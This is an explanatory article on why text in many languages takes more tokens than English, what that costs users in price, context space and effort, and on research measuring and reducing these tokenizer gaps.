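# What language models cost users who differ from the default user

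## Tokens, prices and the default user

A large language model is a program that continues a text, for example by answering a question. It produces the text in small pieces called tokens, one at a time. A token may be a whole word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a single byte. Companies such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude) charge by the token. The same content takes more tokens in most languages than in English, so two people who ask the same question in different languages can pay different amounts. Separately, when a question does not say who is asking, the answer still has to be written for some kind of user, and people it does not suit must explain themselves, ask again or make do.

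### How a tokenizer builds its vocabulary

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens using a fixed list of pieces, its vocabulary, which developers create before they train the model. They usually create it with byte-pair encoding (BPE). *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted BPE from a 1994 data compression algorithm for use in machine translation. Translation systems typically had a vocabulary of 30,000 to 50,000 words and could not produce a word outside it. With a vocabulary of word pieces, a system can also form words that were not in its training data.

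The method begins with single characters. It counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a training text, joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and counts again. The toy text that Sennrich and colleagues use contains "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times, with a special symbol (here a dot, ·) at the end of each word. At the start, e and s stand side by side nine times, six in "newest" and three in "widest"; w and e do so eight times, l and o seven. The pairs s + t and t + · also reach nine, and the program takes whichever of the tied pairs it met first. The first four merges go like this:

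| Merge | Pair joined | Occurrences | "newest" afterwards | "lower" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | 9 | n e w es t · | l o w e r · |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | n e w est · | l o w e r · |
| 3 | est + · | 9 | n e w est· | l o w e r · |
| 4 | l + o | 7 | n e w est· | lo w e r · |

Each merge adds one entry to the vocabulary, so the eleven starting symbols have become fifteen. After ten merges, "newest" and "low" are single tokens, "widest" is split into three (wi, d, est·), and "lower", the rarest of the four words, is still split into four (low, e, r, ·). The developer chooses only the number of merges; Sennrich and colleagues used 89,500 for a joint English and German vocabulary. To process a new text, the tokenizer splits each word into characters and repeats the merges in the order it learned them. With these ten merges, it splits "lowest", which never occurs in the toy text, into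 low + est·.

The number of tokens a word takes therefore depends heavily on how often its parts appeared in the training text. Suppose someone adds the Hindi word पानी ("water") to the toy text once. Each of its character pairs occurs only once, so the first fifteen merges still join parts of the English words. After those merges, all four English words are single tokens, while पानी is still split into separate characters.

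Real vocabularies are far larger, but they also split rare words into more tokens. In an example from Cook's *The difference between tokens and words* (2025), " trumpet" is one token and "flugelhorn" is four, while the first name "Chuck" is one and the surname "Mangione" is two. The training text also doesn't have to resemble what people say to each other. Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*, point out that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had a single token for "BuyableInstoreAndOnline", probably left over from an online shop's software, but split the everyday Arabic word for "why" into individual letters.

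### Scripts and bytes

Many current tokenizers build tokens from the bytes that computers use to store characters, so they can represent any character. UTF-8, the usual standard for storing text, uses one to four bytes per character (Yergeau, 2003, *UTF-8, a transformation format of ISO 10646*). An English letter takes one byte, and a character of Devanagari (the script of Hindi) or Ethiopic (the script of Amharic) takes three.

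"Water" thus starts out as five bytes, and पानी, with its four characters, as twelve. The Hindi word needs several merges to reach whole characters, which is where the English word begins. If a script is rare in the training text, many of those merges never happen. Petrov and colleagues give an example from Shan, a language of Myanmar, in which one word for "you" consists of a consonant and three diacritics, or twelve bytes. The tokenizer that ChatGPT and GPT-4 used in 2023 split it into nine tokens, compared with one for the English "you". A single word proves little about a language, and frequency is not the only cause, since languages also differ in how many characters they need for the same content.

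### What providers charge for

Providers count two streams of tokens and price them separately. Input tokens are those that the user sends, and output tokens are those that the model generates. For models that reason before they answer, the output includes reasoning tokens, which the user may never see; according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, the company bills these at the output rate. The charge for one request is then

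(input tokens × input price) + (output tokens × output price).

Output tokens cost more than input tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists $10 and $50. The price per token is the same in every language, so costs differ between languages only because the number of tokens does. OpenAI warned in its 2024 help page *What are tokens?* that a higher ratio of tokens to characters can make its service more expensive in languages other than English.

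In a conversation, the model has access to earlier turns only if they are sent again as input. Anthropic's *Context windows* explains that the input for each turn contains the whole conversation so far. At the listed price of Claude Fable 5.2, a question of 100 tokens and an answer of 400 cost about 1.7 cents. If the answer doesn't address the question and the user needs two more rounds of the same length, the inputs are 100, 600 and 1,100 tokens, and the outputs add up to 1,200. Correcting the model takes the user's time and raises the total cost to about 6.2 cents. Providers discount input that they have stored from a previous turn, but the discount doesn't apply to the two extra answers.

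Developers who build products on a model pay these charges first, and may or may not pass them on to their users. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists all prices in US dollars, so the same bill takes a larger share of income where incomes are lower. Monthly subscribers are not billed by the token, but long conversations can still use up more of their allowance. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* says this happens when a conversation grows so long that the system has to summarise its earlier parts.

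The context window, the most text a model can take into account at once, is also measured in tokens. It holds the user's prompt, the earlier turns and the answer. Claude Fable 5.2 has a window of one million tokens and GPT-6 Astra one of 1,050,000. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 English words, by OpenAI's rule of thumb that an English token is about three quarters of a word. If a language needs twice as many tokens for the same content, half as much fits in the same window. Anthropic cautions that accuracy and recall decline as the window fills.

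Researchers had measured how finely tokenizers split different languages since at least 2019, for instance by counting tokens per word. In 2023, two groups studied how these differences affect the people who use and pay for the models. Petrov and colleagues, at the University of Oxford, tested a range of tokenizers on the same 2,000 sentences in 200 languages; as far as they knew, nobody had compared token counts on translations of the same text before. They defined the premium of language A relative to language B as |t(s_A)| / |t(s_B)|, where s_A and s_B are the same sentence in the two languages and |t(s)| is the number of tokens that tokenizer t makes of it. With English as B, this is the tokenization premium, and a premium of 2 means twice as many tokens as in English. They argued that a high premium raises the price, slows the service and reduces the amount of text a model can handle.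 Ahia, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Do All Languages Cost the Same?*, examined both the cost and the quality of results from OpenAI's paid service in 22 languages. They concluded that speakers of many supported languages were overcharged for poorer results, and that these speakers tended to come from regions where the service was already less affordable. The two groups worked at the same time and reached similar conclusions about token counts. OpenAI has since introduced newer tokenizers, so the 2023 figures are a baseline for the models sold today.

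### The default user

The request "Plan a menu for my wedding" gives no country, religion, season, budget or number of guests. A model might propose a green salad, a choice of beef or salmon, and champagne for the toast. That suits a couple whose guests sit down to a plated dinner, eat meat and drink alcohol. A Muslim couple would have to remove the champagne and ask for halal meat. A Jain family, whose cooking excludes meat, fish and often root vegetables, would have to start again. No menu would suit all three, and any menu depends on some assumption about the guests.

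The default user is the person whose language, culture and circumstances a model's answers suit when the prompt says nothing about them. A model can have a default user even if nobody had such a person in mind. The answers show who the default user is, and it may be a different person for weddings than for tax advice. The default user can also belong to a minority, as English speakers do worldwide.

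Prompts that leave this kind of gap are common. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort 3,580 queries from five collections that researchers use to test models. About 76% allowed many different detailed answers, 19% depended on opinion or personal values, and 18% lacked information that an answer needed (a query could fall into several categories). In a separate check, three models all flagged the same 1,881 queries, just over half, as needing more context. The missing context included the asker's location, age, expertise, profession and cultural background. The exact shares deserve some caution because models did the sorting and test collections are not a sample of everyday use, but people at home probably don't write much fuller prompts than these.

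Defaults are useful. As Malaviya and colleagues note, people leave things out to save time or because they are not yet sure what they need, and a model that demanded a full description of every user would be tiresome for everyone. But defaults save some users more effort than others. The default user can type six words and get a usable menu, while someone else has to add a sentence at the start, correct the first answer, or accept a worse one. The model could ask a question first, which would spare the second user some guesswork about what to specify, but the default user would then have to answer it too.

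Some of the default comes from the enormous body of text on which a model first learns to predict the next token. Some may come from alignment training, a later stage in which developers give the model examples of instructions with good answers. They then have it produce several answers to the same prompt, people or other models pick the better ones, and further training makes similar answers more likely. If 80 out of 100 raters prefer the salmon and champagne and 20 prefer a vegetarian menu, a model tuned only for the highest average approval would give the first menu every time, rather than four times in five. Developers usually weaken this effect by keeping the model close to its earlier behaviour, but when users do not say who they are, pooled preferences still push the model towards whatever the largest group of raters likes.

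### Five kinds of cost

A user who differs from the default can pay in several ways:

- money, as a charge by the token or in the price of a product built on a model
- waiting time, since a model writes its answer token by token
- lost context capacity, the content that no longer fits into the window
- lower quality, whether through errors or through answers that fit the asker's circumstances badly
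- prompting effort, the words, turns, time and knowledge that a user spends to get an acceptable answer

People can trade one of these burdens for another. A Hindi speaker who writes in English uses fewer tokens but puts in more effort, and may be less precise. A couple that accepts the first menu saves effort but gets a worse result. A study that measures only one of the five can therefore underestimate the burden, because users may have chosen to bear it in another form.

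A gap between groups doesn't show that fitting a model to a default user has made it worse for others, since a gap can open while everyone gains. In a tokenizer with a given vocabulary size, languages compete for entries, so an entry used for a frequent English string is unavailable for Amharic. Alignment training doesn't divide a fixed resource in this way. Learning from one group's preferences might improve the answers for everyone, though less for some, or it might push a model away from answers that had suited other people. Distinguishing these effects requires comparing the same model before and after the training.

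Developers fix the tokenizer before alignment training begins, so alignment training cannot cause unequal token counts. But it can make them more expensive by teaching a model to give longer answers, since the extra sentences cost most in the languages that need the most tokens per sentence.

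## Token counts for the same text in different languages

One sentence is too small a sample to represent a language, so researchers add up the tokens over a whole parallel text, in which every sentence has a counterpart in each language. For a tokenizer T and a language L, the tokenization premium is then

P_T(L) = Σᵢ |T(xᵢ^L)| / Σᵢ |T(xᵢ^en)|

where xᵢ^en is the i-th English sentence, xᵢ^L is the same sentence in L, and |T(x)| is again the number of tokens.

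Most published token counts come from three parallel texts. FLORES-200 has about 2,000 sentences from Wikipedia in 200 languages. NTREX-128 has 1,997 sentences of English news, professionally translated into 128 languages and regional varieties. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is much shorter, about 1,750 words in English, but it is available in about 390 languages, including many that the two larger collections lack.

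### How the formula and the baseline change the result

The formula above adds up the token counts before dividing. In *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, Roy, Roy and Patel (2026) instead calculate the ratio for each of 120 short texts about Python programming and average the results. The two methods can give very different answers. Suppose a two-token error message takes six tokens in translation and a 100-token explanation takes 150. The average ratio is 2.25, but the two texts together take only 1.53 times as many tokens. Averaging the ratios gives a short phrase as much weight as a long explanation, so it is a poor guide to cost.

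Fertility, the average number of tokens per word, causes more trouble. It works well for comparing tokenizers on one language, but a word holds different amounts of content in different languages. The Swahili word *nitakupenda* means "I will love you". If a tokenizer splits it into four pieces and gives each English word one token, both versions take four tokens and the premium is 1. Yet fertility is 4 in Swahili and 1 in English, which looks like a fourfold gap. The two measures are related as follows:

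premium = (fertility in L ÷ fertility in English) × (words in L ÷ words in English)

Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, measured 20 African languages and used the ratio of fertilities (tokens per word) alone as the premium. That is correct only when both versions of a text have the same number of words. For French, included for comparison, the ratio is 1.18 on the tokenizer that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o and kept for GPT-5. Serval (2026), in *The Invisible Language Tax*, counted all the tokens in a different text with the same tokenizer and got 1.36. A French version with about 15% more words than the English would account for the difference.

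In Zulu, which packs a lot into each word, the error probably goes the other way. Somide's ratio is 2.26, while Câmara (2026), in *Inherited Weights*, counted all the tokens in 27 articles of the Universal Declaration and got 1.62. Nigerian Pidgin is the oddest case, with 1.03 on Somide's news text and 2.13 on Câmara's declaration. Pidgin takes much of its vocabulary from English, so the tokenizer may split its words almost as efficiently as English ones, while the Pidgin version of the declaration is much longer. Somide and Câmara used different texts as well as different formulas, so these pairs can't show exactly how much of the gap comes from each. Somide acknowledges that word counts are unreliable for languages like Zulu, and also reports characters and bytes per token, which rank the scripts in the same order.

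The premium also depends on how many tokens a tokenizer uses for English. Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, compared two tokenizers from the Indian company Sarvam AI. Relative to each tokenizer's own English count, the Hindi premium is 1.14 for Sarvam-1 and 1.31 for the newer Sarvam-30B. But Sarvam-1 needs 17% more tokens for English than GPT-4o's tokenizer does, which lowers its premium. When Arimbur and colleagues divided both Hindi counts by GPT-4o's English count instead, both premiums were 1.33.

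Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's tokenizer, but it offers a service that estimates token counts, and Serval used this to measure the tokenizer that Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 share. The English half of NTREX-128 came to 84,000 tokens, compared with 52,000 to 54,000 on six other tokenizers, and the French half came to 122,000. Claude's French premium is therefore 1.45, lower than the 1.58 of Meta's Llama 3, but the ratio is low because Claude's English count is high. If both models' French counts are divided by GPT-4o's English count instead, Claude's ratio rises to about 2.35 and Llama's stays at about 1.6. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of multilingual models, also found that Claude 4.7 and 4.8 use more tokens for English than other model families do, with an average of 3.1 characters per token against 4.2 to 4.8.

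A comparison between people who use the same model in different languages should divide each language's token count by that model's count for the same text in English. Someone choosing between models needs one denominator for all of them, along with their prices, because a provider that splits text into more tokens may charge less per token.

### The 2023 figures

Petrov and colleagues ran FLORES-200 through very different kinds of tokenizers. With GPT-2's tokenizer, Pangasinan (spoken in the Philippines) came closest to English but still took 66% more tokens, while Shan took 18.76 times as many. GPT-4's tokenizer, cl100k_base, has a larger vocabulary and was somewhat more even. Compared with English, it needed 1.48 times as many tokens for Portuguese, 1.64 for Italian, 2.64 for Bulgarian, 3.04 for Standard Arabic, 11.70 for Burmese and 15.05 for Shan. The Shan figure is the source of the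 often-repeated claim that some languages need 15 times as many tokens as English.

Much lower premiums were already possible at the time. MuRIL, a model for English and 16 Indian languages, needed 1.21 times as many tokens for Odia as for English. GPT-4's tokenizer needed 12.48 times as many, even though Odia has tens of millions of speakers. Even on tokenizers built for French, German and Vietnamese, English had the token count closest to the target language's, ahead of Catalan for the French tokenizer and Dutch for the German one.

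Petrov and colleagues also tested ByT5, which has no learned vocabulary and reads text byte by byte. Its premiums ranged from 0.87 for Cantonese to 3.94 for Shan, so Shan text takes roughly four times as many bytes as the same text in English. GPT-4's vocabulary raised that ratio to fifteen because its merges shortened English far more than Shan. ByT5 narrows the gap partly by making English longer, since each English letter becomes its own token.

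### Premiums on the tokenizers of 2026

Serval repeated the exercise on NTREX-128 with the tokenizers of seven model families widely used in 2026. The table gives the premiums for six of them. Claude is missing because Serval measured it only for French and Chinese (1.15).

| Language | GPT-4o and GPT-5 | Gemma 3 (Google) | Tekken (Mistral) | Llama 3 (Meta) | DeepSeek V3 and V4 | Qwen3 (Alibaba) |
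|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese (simplified) | 1.26 | 1.09 | 1.40 | 1.31 | 0.95 | 1.03 |
| Spanish | 1.26 | 1.23 | 1.26 | 1.46 | 1.43 | 1.45 |
| German | 1.30 | 1.31 | 1.29 | 1.56 | 1.50 | 1.54 |
| French | 1.36 | 1.41 | 1.31 | 1.58 | 1.55 | 1.56 |
| Arabic | 1.43 | 1.52 | 1.30 | 1.73 | 1.70 | 1.66 |
| Basque | 1.61 | 1.67 | 1.54 | 1.88 | 1.75 | 1.89 |
| Hindi | 1.61 | 1.34 | 1.84 | 2.63 | 2.90 | 4.56 |
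| Wolof | 1.62 | 1.64 | 1.73 | 1.78 | 1.75 | 1.79 |
| Tahitian | 2.08 | 2.22 | 2.27 | 2.35 | 2.36 | 2.34 |
| Khmer | 3.24 | 2.43 | 14.32 | 8.50 | 6.46 | 6.27 |

French needs 31% to 58% more tokens than English, although it is one of the best-represented languages on the internet. It has between the 9th and 24th lowest token count of the 124 translations that Serval compared, depending on the tokenizer. The median translation needs 1.69 to 2.15 times as many tokens as English. Chinese needs fewer tokens than French on every tokenizer except Mistral's, and slightly fewer than English on DeepSeek's.

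For some languages, token counts depend greatly on the model. Khmer, the main language of Cambodia, takes 2.43 times as many tokens as English on Google's tokenizer and 14.32 times as many on Mistral's. *M-GATE* reports a similar ratio of about 13 for Khmer on Mistral, and no ratio above 3.4 for any script on Google. The ratios for Wolof and Tahitian, which use Latin letters, vary fairly little between models, so their speakers have less to gain from switching.

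Part of any premium comes from the length of the text. The French version of NTREX-128 has 1.18 times as many characters as the English, and GPT-4o's tokenizer produces 1.15 times as many tokens per character for the French. Multiplying these factors gives the premium of 1.36. On Llama 3, the second factor is 1.33. Serval treats this calculation as a description of the premium rather than an explanation, because a tokenizer can store a long French word as a single token. Serval also trained several tokenizers on different mixes of French and English. These experiments reduced the gap by changing how the tokenizer was built, as did those in *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (Arnett et al., 2025).

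Text in a minority language often takes more tokens than the same text in the majority language around it. Serval found that the Universal Declaration takes about 20% more tokens in Occitan than in French, 45% more in Breton and 130% more in Tahitian. In Câmara's counts for South America with GPT-4o's tokenizer, Spanish has a premium of 1.23, Quechua 1.59 and Guarani 2.11, so the same articles take about 1.7 times as many tokens in Guarani as in Spanish.

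Text in the smaller national languages of rich countries also takes more tokens than the same text in English. *The Nordic token tax* (Silfverström, 2026) compared the token counts billed for the same 3,000 sentences across twelve recent models from nine developers. Swedish took between 32% and 68% more tokens than English, and Finnish took up to twice as many. On GPT-6.1, "meeting" is one token and its Swedish equivalent, *mötet*, is two.

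The widest gap in the recent figures comes from CLEAR, a research alliance for language equity in AI. According to IT之家's *新研究称AI模型使用成本受不同语种影响，Token消耗量最高可相差17倍* (2026), a Chinese summary of an article in the magazine Rest of World, CLEAR compared 200 languages and found that one could take up to 17 times as many tokens as another in the same model. Among the 20 languages most common on the internet, the one with the most tokens took 1.5 to 5 times as many as the one with the fewest. The baseline for these ratios is the language with the fewest tokens, which may not be English. On DeepSeek's tokenizer, for example, Khmer takes 6.5 times as many tokens as English but 6.8 times as many as Chinese. CLEAR's 17 is therefore not directly comparable with the 15 that Petrov and colleagues reported for Shan, and it doesn't show that the problem has got worse.

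Several of these researchers have a commercial interest in the subject. Serval's laboratory has built a French tokenizer, Arimbur and colleagues have built one for 204 languages, and Câmara founded a company that develops language models. That is a reason to look closely at which languages and rivals they chose to compare. Anyone can easily check the counts, at least for public tokenizers, by running the same text through the same program, which should give the same number.

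### Large gains for some languages, none for others

Arimbur and colleagues tested nine tokenizers on every language of India in FLORES-200, a total of 25 combinations of language and script. The premium for Marathi fell from 5.04 with GPT-4's tokenizer to 1.82 with GPT-4o's. For Hindi it fell from 4.78 to 1.57, and for Kannada from 8.87 to 1.98. The same Marathi text would take almost two thirds fewer tokens with the newer tokenizer.

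With GPT-4o's tokenizer, Odia's token count relative to English fell by about 60%, from 12.48 to 5.01, but it is still almost three times that of Bengali, its neighbour. Some other languages gained little or nothing. Santali, in its own Ol Chiki script, rose from 12.76 to 13.72, and Mizo, which uses Latin letters, fell only from 1.96 to 1.81. No Indian language reached parity with English, and eight of the 25 combinations still needed at least twice as many tokens.

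Sarvam-30B keeps all 25 between 1.21 and 2.50, including Odia at 1.43 and Santali at 1.81, so these two languages don't inherently need five or fourteen times as many tokens as English. But even a tokenizer designed for Indian languages can handle one script much worse than another. People write Kashmiri in both Devanagari and Arabic script, and on Sarvam-1 the premium is 1.74 for Devanagari and 7.25 for Arabic. A Kashmiri speaker's costs can therefore depend mainly on which script they use. On GPT-4o's tokenizer, the premiums are closer, at 2.20 and 2.58.

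Somide compared English with 19 African languages on FLORES-200, using 11 tokenizers, and English had fewer tokens per word in all 209 combinations. The smallest ratio to English was 1.29, for Swahili on BLOOM, a model designed to be multilingual. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, the median was 1.88. The exact values are doubtful because they compare tokens per word, but the general result probably holds, because Câmara's ratios for African languages with GPT-4o's tokenizer, which use full token counts, are all above 1.4.

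Amharic shows the clearest improvement. Its ratio fell from 9.67 on Meta's Llama 3.1 to 3.05 on Llama 4, which has a larger vocabulary and more multilingual training text. The ratio is 2.47 on Google's Gemma 4 but 7.36 on GPT-4o's tokenizer. The choice of formula can't explain gaps this large, because the models all tokenized the same Amharic sentences and their English counts are nearly the same.

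N'Ko, a West African script for the Manding languages, has seen almost no progress. Ten of the eleven tokenizers had ratios between 8.62 and 8.92, and nine of them produced practically the same count, about 10.87 tokens per word. Tokenizers from different companies would probably not agree so closely if they had learned different N'Ko merges, so they most likely had none and split the text into single bytes. A larger vocabulary helps a script only if some of the added entries belong to that script. Qwen 3, the exception, had a ratio of 5.96 even though its vocabulary is much smaller than Gemma 4's.

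### How much the text matters

For some languages, very different texts give similar premiums. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, the Hindi premium is 1.53 on the Universal Declaration, 1.57 on FLORES-200, 1.61 on NTREX-128 and 1.72 on the programming texts of Roy and colleagues. This is good evidence that formal writing in Hindi takes roughly 1.5 to 1.75 times as many tokens as the same writing in English with this tokenizer.

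Estimates for Yoruba agree less closely. Roy and colleagues found a premium of 2.37 on the same tokenizer, higher than for Arabic, Bengali, Hindi or Tamil, even though Yoruba uses Latin letters. They point to its tone marks and dotted letters, which a tokenizer may cover badly. Câmara's count on the declaration gives 3.14, while Somide's ratio on FLORES-200 is 1.85. Some of this spread comes from Somide's use of fertility. The programming texts also have a weakness, because Roy and colleagues translated them into Yoruba by machine and checked them only for obvious errors. The premium for Yoruba is clearly substantial, but a precise figure would be misleading.

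The Universal Declaration is a particularly small sample, and its legal language is unlike ordinary speech. Câmara compared two Brazilian Portuguese translations of it and got premiums of 1.15 and 1.22 with the same tokenizer. That difference is too small to matter for most purposes, but the Vietnamese results have larger anomalies. Câmara's Vietnamese premium is 3.56 on GPT-4o's tokenizer and 1.47 on Qwen 2.5's. On GPT-4's tokenizer it is 4.45, whereas Petrov and colleagues found 2.45 with FLORES-200. The file may store Vietnamese accents separately from their letters, which readers can't see and some tokenizers correct before counting. Câmara doesn't discuss the discrepancy, and it would be unwise to rely on the Vietnamese figures until someone does.

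A very low count can also be a sign that the tokenizer has failed. Some older tokenizers replace anything they don't recognise with a single "unknown" token. If such a tokenizer has no Devanagari letters, it may turn a long Hindi word into one token, and the model can no longer tell which word it was. Câmara found that Tucano, a Brazilian model, lost up to half of the text in non-Latin scripts this way, and left those languages out of the model's results. Petrov and colleagues excluded a language whenever more than 10% of its characters were unknown to a tokenizer, which removed 42% of the languages for Google's FlanT5. Tokenizers that fall back on bytes don't have this problem, but a low count from them still doesn't guarantee a good answer.

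None of the three main collections resembles a conversation with a chatbot, where people write in fragments, with slang, spelling mistakes and words from other languages. The premium may be higher or lower for such text. Arimbur and colleagues note that a short Marathi sentence about going to the market takes only six tokens on GPT-4o's tokenizer, although the Marathi in FLORES-200 takes 82% more tokens than the English. Technical conversations may have a lower premium than ordinary prose because they keep English terms. In the Bengali programming texts, Roy and colleagues left names such as "TypeError" in English. The longest texts had an average premium of 1.50, but those written almost entirely in Bengali script averaged 1.79.

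Most of the sentences were also translated from English. A premium measured on them therefore reflects what an English writer chose to say and the length a careful translator needed to say it. A Khmer speaker who wasn't translating might write something shorter, but parallel text can't be used to check this.

### Typing in Latin letters

Many people in India type their languages in Latin letters, often mixed with English. Hindi in this form is known as Hinglish. Arimbur and colleagues measured its token premium over English using PHINC, a collection of 13,732 Hinglish social media posts with human English translations. The premium was 1.36 on GPT-4's tokenizer and 1.28 on GPT-4o's, far below the 4.78 for Hindi in Devanagari on GPT-4's tokenizer. The English words in Hinglish posts keep their token counts low. The posts also have 8% more words than the translations, which accounts for some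 of the remaining premium.

Arimbur and colleagues couldn't use PHINC to measure how many tokens the same post would have taken in Devanagari, so they used Dakshina, a collection of Wikipedia text in 12 South Asian languages that native speakers rewrote in Latin letters. On GPT-4's tokenizer, the Latin version took between 25% and 53% as many tokens as the original script. Someone who typed Telugu in Latin letters used a quarter of the tokens needed for Telugu script, and so avoided most of the premium.

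On GPT-4o's tokenizer, most of the saving from Latin letters is gone. They still save 30% in Punjabi and Sinhala, but for most of the languages the two versions are within about 10% of each other, and in Hindi the Latin version now takes 8% more tokens. On Sarvam-30B, the Latin version takes 9% to 37% more tokens in ten of the eleven Indian languages. Sarvam-1 has a small vocabulary built around Indian scripts, and the Latin version takes 55% to 86% more tokens there in the nine languages whose scripts belong to the same family as Devanagari.

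The token premium for romanized Hindi seems to have fallen slightly, and much less than the premium for Devanagari. Multiplying the Hindi premium on FLORES-200 by the Dakshina ratio gives a premium for Hindi in Latin letters of 1.9 on GPT-4's tokenizer, 1.7 on GPT-4o's and 1.6 on Sarvam-30B's. These figures are approximate because the two collections differ. Dakshina's spelling is also more careful than most people's. Casual spelling varies from one writer to the next, which gives a tokenizer fewer repeated strings to learn, but Arimbur and colleagues had no parallel text with which to measure this outside Hinglish.

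## Experiments on why some languages need more tokens

Khmer text can need more tokens than English for several reasons at once. A commercial tokenizer's training text contains far less Khmer than English, each Khmer character takes three bytes, and a Khmer translation may have more characters than the English original. Researchers can't separate these causes using token counts alone, so they have trained their own tokenizers and changed one thing at a time.

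### One tokenizer for each language

Arnett et al. tested whether unequal amounts of training text explain the premium. They trained about 7,000 tokenizers, covering 97 languages and several vocabulary sizes and algorithms. Each was trained on 300 megabytes of text in one language. They counted the tokens each tokenizer needed for FLORES-200 in its language, and compared languages at the same vocabulary size.

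Although the languages did not compete for vocabulary entries, their token counts still differed widely, and English had one of the lowest. Unequal training text therefore does not fully explain the differences. Giving proportionally more training text to languages that need more bytes for the same content did not reduce their token counts. The differences were just as wide with Unigram, an algorithm that starts with a large vocabulary and removes the least useful entries.

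With a vocabulary of 65,536 entries, the overlap between training text and test text accounted for 24% of the variation between languages. The average length of the tokens used accounted for 17%, and the proportion of spaces in the text for 16%. These factors are correlated, and together they explained only about 30%.

The overlap mattered little. Arnett et al. retrained the tokenizers for seven languages with very high token counts, including Khmer, Burmese and Maltese, on text that matched an English text sentence by sentence. The counts changed by about 1%.

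Spaces had a larger effect. Most tokenizers split text at spaces before BPE begins, and no merge can cross a split. With these tokenizers, a text needs at least as many tokens as it has words, however large the vocabulary. One sentence in FLORES-200, about a printable chip that sorts cells, has 28 words in Finnish, 43 in English and 44 in Scottish Gaelic, so the Gaelic version needs at least 44 tokens.

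A superword tokenizer removes this limit because it can join neighbouring words that often occur together, such as "to be", into a single token. When Arnett et al. trained superword tokenizers, the average token count fell and differed less between languages at every vocabulary size they tried. One drawback is that training is slow. According to *Faster Superword Tokenization* (2026), one such method needed a few hours on 100 processors for 10 gigabytes of text. Arnett et al. also wonder whether tokens can become too long, since a model does a fixed amount of computation per token and would do less for the same text if it had fewer tokens.

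Larger vocabularies reduced the token count in every language but didn't make the counts significantly more equal. The counts varied much less when each language had its own vocabulary size, because some languages need more entries than others to reach the same count. For each language, Arnett et al. fitted a curve of token count against vocabulary size, used it to find the size that should give a common target count, and trained a new tokenizer of that size.

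Extra vocabulary entries take up some of a model's parameters (adjustable numbers), because the model stores one list of numbers for reading each token and usually another for writing it. In *One Byte, One Token*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) worked with Qwen3.8-27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba whose 248,320 entries took up about 2.5 billion of the 26.9 billion parameters in its language part.

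Surprisingly, languages in Latin letters needed more tokens than those in Cyrillic or in the rarer scripts, a difference Arnett et al. attribute to spaces. Languages that need more bytes for the same content even had slightly lower token counts. Three-byte characters are therefore not much of a handicap if the tokenizer has enough text in the script to learn its common strings. But the number of characters in a text and the number of bytes per character still had some effect after the changes to spaces and vocabulary sizes.

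### How much French a tokenizer needs

Commercial tokenizers put languages in competition. Serval studied this on a small scale with French and English. He trained tokenizers with 50,000 entries on 48 million bytes of European Parliament proceedings, changing only the proportion of the two languages, and tested them on 1,000 parallel sentences.

The French premium was about 1.82 with no French in the training text and 1.17 with 25% French. Between 25% and 75%, the French token count fell by only another 2.3%, while the English token count rose by 3.8%. At the highest share of French, the premium fell to about 0.75, meaning that English needed more tokens than French.

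The first French entries save the most tokens because they cover the most common strings, such as "les" and "dans". Later entries cover rarer words, so a modest share of French brings most of the benefit. On the same 1,000 sentences, seven commercial tokenizers had French premiums between 1.24 and 1.51, but Serval cautions that his experiment doesn't explain why they do worse. These tokenizers must cover many languages and computer code with one vocabulary, and their training texts are not public.

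Serval's split of the French premium into text length and tokens per character doesn't reveal the causes either. It doesn't show that the French language is responsible for the length factor of 1.18 and the developer for the rest, because the character counts cancel out when the two factors are multiplied, whatever the causes are. For example, the French *maintenant* has ten letters and the English "now" has three. If a vocabulary contains both, each takes one token and the premium is 1, but the split still gives a length factor of 3.33 and a tokens-per-character factor of 0.3.

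Serval then built a tokenizer for French with the same vocabulary size as Mistral's. On six collections of text that he had set aside for a final test, it used 11.5% fewer tokens than Mistral's for French and 3.7% fewer for English. But on NTREX-128, it used 30% more tokens for Spanish, 38% more for German and about twice as many for Chinese. It also used more tokens for two of France's regional languages, 4% more for Breton and 7% more for Corsican.

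### Letting the worst-served language choose the next merge

Ordinary BPE picks the pair of tokens that is most frequent in the whole training text, which usually means a pair that is frequent in English. Foroutan, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding*, changed this rule. At every step, their program does the following:

1. It counts the tokens that each language currently needs for a small parallel text.
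2. It selects the language with the highest count.
3. It finds the most frequent pair in that language's part of the training text.
4. It merges this pair wherever it occurs, in any language.

Suppose the parallel text currently takes 2,000 tokens in English and 4,000 in Hindi. The next merge goes to Hindi, even if its most frequent pair occurs 300 times and an English pair occurs 50,000 times. Hindi keeps getting merges until some other language has the highest count. In mathematical terms, ordinary BPE looks for the list of merges m that gives the best compression overall, while the parity-aware version looks for

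max over m of [ min over languages ℓ of CR(ℓ, m) ]

where CR is the compression rate, the amount of content per token. Only the building of the vocabulary changes. The finished tokenizer works like any other.

Foroutan and colleagues measured inequality between languages with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. It is 0 when every language needs the same number of tokens and approaches 1 when they are extremely unequal. For 30 languages and a vocabulary of 128,000 entries, the new rule lowered the coefficient from 0.064 to 0.007, while average compression across the languages barely changed. They also trained models with three billion parameters on a variant that uses ordinary BPE for the first half of the merges and the new rule for the rest. These models did about as well on tests, including in English, as models with an ordinary tokenizer.

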